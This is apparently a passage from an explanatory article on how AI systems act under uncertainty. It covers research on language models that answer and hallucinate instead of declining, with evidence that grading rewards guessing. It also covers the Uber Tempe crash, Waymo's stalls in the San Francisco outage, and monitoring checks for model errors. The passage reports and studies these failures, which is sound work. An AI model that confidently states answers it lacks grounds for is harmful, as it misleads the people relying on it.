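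*Nature* published a later version of the argument on April 22, 2026, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Kalai and colleagues include a real case that resembles the table. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than OpenAI's GPT-5-mini but makes far more errors.

The pattern has persisted in some newer models, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two days after that article. According to Live in the Future, a website that reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on the AA-Omniscience knowledge test, a record at the time, with a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. If that rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, GPT-5.5 answered about 38% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 5%. It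 would then score about 19 points per 100 questions if each wrong answer lost 1 point, and about −57 if each lost 3. OpenAI has since released other models, which may decline more often.

The incentive argument proves what a score-maximizing model should do, but not that graders' habits are the main reason real models guess. Tülu 3 abstained less often after its last training stage, which rewarded correct answers, and this is some evidence for that explanation.

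### Stated confidence that doesn't affect the decision

Confidence targets work only if models respond to them. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer, which was as high as 100 points, and let them answer or decline. They also asked each model to state its confidence as a number. With a penalty of λ, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

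The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Explicitly telling them to base the decision on that confidence made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions and applied the formula to their stated confidence. The next table gives results for four models on HLE, a collection of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are scaled to make different penalties comparable.

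| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with that confidence | Score, model decides | Score, formula decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |

The formula removed at least two thirds of each model's losses, so the stated confidence contained information that the models didn't use when deciding whether to answer. But every score was still below zero, the score a system would get by declining every question. The stated confidence was also far too high, with an average gap between confidence and actual accuracy of about 50 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 58 for GPT-5-mini. Both models would therefore need better confidence estimates as well as better decisions.

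Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence a model states may not reflect its internal uncertainty, and that its decision to answer might match that uncertainty better. Outside researchers can't check this for many commercial models because they have no access to the internal computations.

### Four substitutes for class confidence

Researchers use several signals in place of a classifier's softmax confidence:

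- **Token probability** is the probability that the model gave to the words it wrote, usually averaged on a logarithmic scale. It can be low because the same answer has many possible wordings, even if the model would give that answer every time.
- **Agreement between samples** comes from asking the same question several times. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong, which gives an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Three matching dates would give zero. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such contradictions as a sign that the model has no stable belief about the answer.
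- **Stated confidence** is a number that the model writes. A variant asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability that it gives to "true".
- **Internal activations** are the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. A small classifier, called a probe, learns from labeled examples to predict from them whether an answer is correct.

### Looking for the decision inside the model

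In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined internal signals in ten openly available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models questions that have no answer or lack the necessary information, and measured the signals just before each model produced its first word. They defined a margin as the highest logit among words that begin an ordinary answer, minus the highest logit among words that begin a refusal such as "I don't know". A margin of zero or more predicts that the model will answer. This prediction matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

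The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was zero or higher on 27% of the unanswerable ones. On those questions, the margin was often lower than usual but not low enough to make the model decline.

To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each feed-forward layer, the two main components of a transformer. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed all the gates toward open in one run and toward closed in another. Gates on unimportant components moved as pushed, so the researchers identified the important components by finding the gates that did not. These made up about 5% of components in the median model.

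Components that favor answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that favor declining, which were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the components that favor declining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but raised refusals of answerable ones from 32% to 42%. A developer could get about the same tradeoff by moving a threshold on the margin, so the intervention made the models more likely to decline without making them better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

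Nguyen and colleagues improved that ability by training a small classifier on the outputs of these components. The classifier raised the share of correct decisions from 69% to 81% and reduced wrongful refusals from 32% to 13%. But HaMI, a probe that uses a layer's full set of activations, made 79% of decisions correctly, so most of the gain is possible without finding the circuit.

These results support the idea that models have usable information about whether a question is unanswerable but answer anyway. They don't show that a model "knows" this in any stronger sense, because the classifier learned from labeled examples of answerable and unanswerable questions, just as Li and colleagues' oracle was trained on familiar and novel pictures. The classifier also worked on two collections it hadn't seen in training, where it beat a threshold on the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

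Semantic entropy did poorly on the same task, with an average AUROC of about 0.53, plausibly because a model can give the same unjustified answer every time. Asked repeatedly about the prednisone, it might always assume a 20 kg dog, and the matching doses would make the answer look reliable.

### Training a model to decline, or withholding its answers

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", or leave the model to answer and withhold answers that score below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues, who found that models trained to abstain do better mainly because they answer better, reached that result by splitting the error rate into parts. At a coverage of c, the error rate among the answers given is

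r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original error rate with no abstention. G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong. G_dis is then 0.8, and 16 of the remaining 70 answers are wrong, or 23%. If training had also corrected four of those 16 errors, G_ans would be 4/70 and the error rate would fall to 17%, even though the model would be no better at choosing which questions to decline.

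Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that gives a model +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three collections of factual questions. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a threshold on token probability and 84.6% for one on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 points. Semantic entropy worked far better here than in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, probably because these questions have known answers and a model that lacks the fact tends to vary its guesses.

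They then trained the same models only to answer correctly and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 points below TruthRL's and 8 to 9 points below that of two other methods for training models to abstain. The advantage over TruthRL came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model, and the average error rate on the other two models was slightly higher than TruthRL's. Training for accuracy also weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, so a developer has to refit the probe after each round of training.

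A threshold also gives a developer much more control than TruthRL over how often the system answers. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for declining, an ideal model would answer whenever its chance of being right exceeded 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, so its coverage should fall considerably as the reward rises. In eight of nine settings, coverage differed by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, the model answered more often when the reward for declining was higher. Changing the incentive during training had little more effect than the penalties that Wang and colleagues wrote into their prompts.

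The strongest case for training comes from Yang and colleagues' experiments with models that either solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. These models choose before attempting an answer, which saves the computation needed to write one. Reinforcement learning gave two small models scores of 0.84 and 0.85 on mathematics, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.70 and 0.71 for separate probes. Those probes used only the question, while Zhang and colleagues scored finished answers. A threshold may therefore be enough once an answer exists, and training may be more useful when the system has to decide beforehand.

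The training method matters a great deal because the same model judges its own ability and solves the problems. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters to output only "solve" or "delegate", it kept 10.5% of its original performance on mathematics. With reinforcement learning, it kept 98.8%. The quality of the decisions also depended on the model and subject. After reinforcement learning, the decisions of the largest Qwen3 model they tested, with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.75 on mathematics but only 0.57 on science, slightly below the 0.61 they scored on science after fine-tuning on the model's own written explanations.

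## What driverless cars do when they are unsure

A language model can leave a question unanswered, but a driverless car in traffic has to do something while it waits for help. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that most such cars stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car assumed that an object it could not identify would stay where it was. In San Francisco, many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped and asked for help at once, and the people answering them could not keep up.

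### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road (Fortune, 2019). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

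Uber's software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It assigned most recognized objects a goal, such as following their lane, and predicted their path from that goal and their previous positions. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as stationary, and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. The "other" label was like the "none of these" answer that OpenMax adds to a classifier, but it made the car drive less carefully.

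Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it also discarded the object's previous positions. Suppose a person is 20 feet from the car's lane and, a second later, 16 feet from it. The software can calculate from these two positions that the person will reach the lane in four more seconds. If the classification changes in between, the software has only the second position and can't tell that the person is moving.

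| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | 45 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 45 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | bicycle | along the next lane |
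| 1.5 | 44 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors tracked Herzberg until the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross in front of the car. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Pedestrians were one of the software's known classes, so the error did not depend on an unfamiliar kind of object.

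At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. Avoiding her required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, which Uber defined as an emergency. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it added this delay to keep false alarms from causing extreme maneuvers. The software did not alert the operator in the driver's seat when the delay began.

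When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. The design did not allow full braking just to make a crash less severe, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of the delay's effect. The car traveled about 22 meters in the last 1.2 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. If the braking had increased no faster than Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit at about 35 mph. Removing the delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also allowed more abrupt braking. A correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have made an emergency stop unnecessary.

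The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its emergency braking on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

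The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. She was distracted by her phone and looked away from the road from six seconds before impact until one second before. She had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system because they rarely have to intervene. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking cannot prevent a crash.

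### Why most alarms are false

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, because even a good detector raises many of them when real hazards are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are novel, and a detector flags 5% of the familiar ones, which makes 4,995 false alarms. If it also catches 35 of the novel inputs, about the rate of the best detectors on mislabeled ImageNet pictures, 0.7% of its alarms are real. If another detector catches 88 with the same number of false alarms, 1.7% of its alarms are real, and a reviewer still checks about 57 false alarms for each real one.

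If a car processed ten inputs a second, the detector would raise an average of 30 false alarms a minute, which is far too many if it braked at each one.

Operators respond by raising the alarm threshold so that the detector flags only the strangest inputs. The next table shows the effect of cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1%, assuming that the scores for familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

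| Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Novel inputs caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 5% | 4,995 | 35 | 0.7% |
| Weaker | 0.1% | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| Stronger | 5% | 4,995 | 88 | 1.7% |
| Stronger | 0.1% | 100 | 39 | 28% |

The higher threshold makes the reviewer's work manageable, but the weaker detector now misses 97 of the 100 novel inputs and the stronger one misses 61. Operators see every false alarm but learn of a missed input only if something goes wrong, so they have a constant reason to raise the threshold. Uber's one-second delay was also meant to reduce false alarms, by making the car wait before it acted on a hazard.

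Researchers test detectors for driving on benchmarks such as Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, where detectors must mark the pixels of unexpected objects in road scenes. Both benchmarks report FPR@95 and average precision, which depends on how common such pixels are. Most of the test pictures were chosen because they contain an unexpected object. Such objects are much rarer on an ordinary drive, so a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false. The benchmarks also score pictures individually, so they would not reveal an object whose label keeps changing over time.

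### Checks that don't use confidence

A label that keeps changing is a warning sign even if the software is confident in each label. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang, Raghavan and colleagues, 2020) includes the Tempe crash among its examples of such errors. The paper's model assertions are short programs that check a model's inputs and outputs for signs of an error. Each returns zero if nothing looks wrong and a higher number for a more serious problem.

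They wrote assertions for several tasks:

- In traffic video, one assertion looks for a vehicle that disappears for a moment and then returns, and another for three vehicles that overlap in an impossible way.
- In a driverless car, an assertion projects the objects found by lidar onto the camera picture and checks whether the camera model found them too.
- In heart recordings, an assertion looks for a diagnosis that changes and then changes back within 30 seconds, because European guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal to detect atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

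Each assertion took at most 60 lines of code. Kang and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen alarms from each one and found that 88% to 100% were real model errors. With only 50 alarms, even a perfect result is compatible with a true rate of about 94%. Some of the ten highest-confidence errors that each video assertion caught had confidence scores around the 94th percentile of all the model's detections, so a monitor that checks only low-confidence outputs would have missed them.

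These results look far better than the 0.7% in the base-rate example, partly because the video model had learned from still photographs and made many mistakes on the night-time street scene used for testing. Contradictory outputs are also direct evidence of an error. If the lidar model detects a car where the camera model detects nothing, at least one of them is wrong. The checks of 50 alarms don't show how many errors the assertions missed. An assertion cannot catch a mistake that the model makes consistently, such as labeling a white dog "cat" in every frame.

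Assertions can also help correct a model. When a car vanishes for one frame, a program can infer its position from the neighboring frames and use the result as a training label. Retraining the video model on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had set off the flickering assertion, raised its detection accuracy from 34.4 to 49.9 out of 100, with no new human labels.

A simple assertion that fires when an object returns to an earlier label within two seconds might have flagged the problem in Tempe. The software's label for Herzberg went from "vehicle" to "other" and back to "vehicle" between 5.6 and 4.2 seconds before impact, so the assertion would have fired on the change back, when the car was about 80 meters away. Steady braking at 2.5 m/s², about a third of Uber's limit, would have stopped the car in time. But nobody has reported how often the assertion would have fired at harmless objects along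 the route, and Uber would still have had to decide what the car should do when it fired.

### San Francisco, December 2025

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator on board. When a car is unsure how to proceed, it automatically contacts a remote team that gives advice but does not take control (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Robotaxi companies around the world use remote help to varying degrees (Insurance Journal, 2025).

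On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals on major streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride and videos of several stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars' rule was to treat dark signals as four-way stops. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent the remote team requests to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. This outage produced "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed the answers. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

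Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission in a filing that signals began to fail around noon, but requests did not rise much above their usual volume until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself.

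The total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers as well as stops at dark signals. Some coverage mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) lists 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The SFMTA cautions that its records were not designed to measure the effects of driverless cars and that these effects are hard to separate from those of the outage.

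Waymo also had a telephone line for police, firefighters and dispatchers who needed a car moved. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent most of the call time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. The outage had also increased 911 calls by about 40%, so dispatchers had less time to wait.

Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that the problem was an "operational management failure". Waymo's figures mostly support him. The cars recognized most dark signals, and asking for confirmation at a few of them would have been sensible, but the number of requests caused the failure.

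### Requests that arrive together

When driverless cars ask people for help, the system can fail quickly once requests exceed its capacity, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once per hour of driving, and each answer takes one person 30 seconds. Seven people can handle the average load, so a company with 20 has plenty to spare. If a power cut makes each car ask once every five minutes of driving, the 20 people can still answer only 40 requests a minute, or one per car every 20 minutes. Each car then drives for five minutes and waits for about 15, so about 600 of the 800 cars are standing still at any moment.

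The average rate of abstention doesn't show whether many cars will need help at the same time. A detector that flags 5% of inputs over 20 days might flag 5% every day, or nothing for 19 days and everything on the last. Events such as power cuts, floods and software updates affect many cars at once, so the number of remote operators needed depends on the busiest hour. KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

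Waiting cars can also block one another. This happened to some robotaxis in San Francisco, according to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Someone may then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the remote team handles each car as a separate case.

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests for remote assistance. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there can treat dark signals as four-way stops without asking. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance." The change resembles raising a detector's alarm threshold, but Waymo makes it only where it has separate evidence of an outage. A car that asks for help less often may miss a reason to wait,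 such as a police officer directing traffic at the intersection.

Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Hundreds of requests within a few minutes suggest a common cause, which the company can respond to as a whole instead of car by car. The blackout setting helps only with outages, but an alert on the total number of requests could detect problems that nobody anticipated, if the cars ask for help.

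In some of Waymo's later failures, cars did not stop when they should have. According to *איבדו שליטה*, a report on the Israeli news site ynet, three Waymo robotaxis entered a closed work zone on a highway near San Francisco on November 5, 2026. California then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways until Waymo could show it had fixed the problem. The report does not connect these incidents to the changes Waymo made after the power cut.

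Flooding has caused both kinds of failure. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles for a software update after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In November its cars stopped on flooded streets in San Francisco and blocked intersections, and the company paused its service there. Stopping was probably safer for passengers than driving into deep water, but it held up other traffic, as it had during the power cut.
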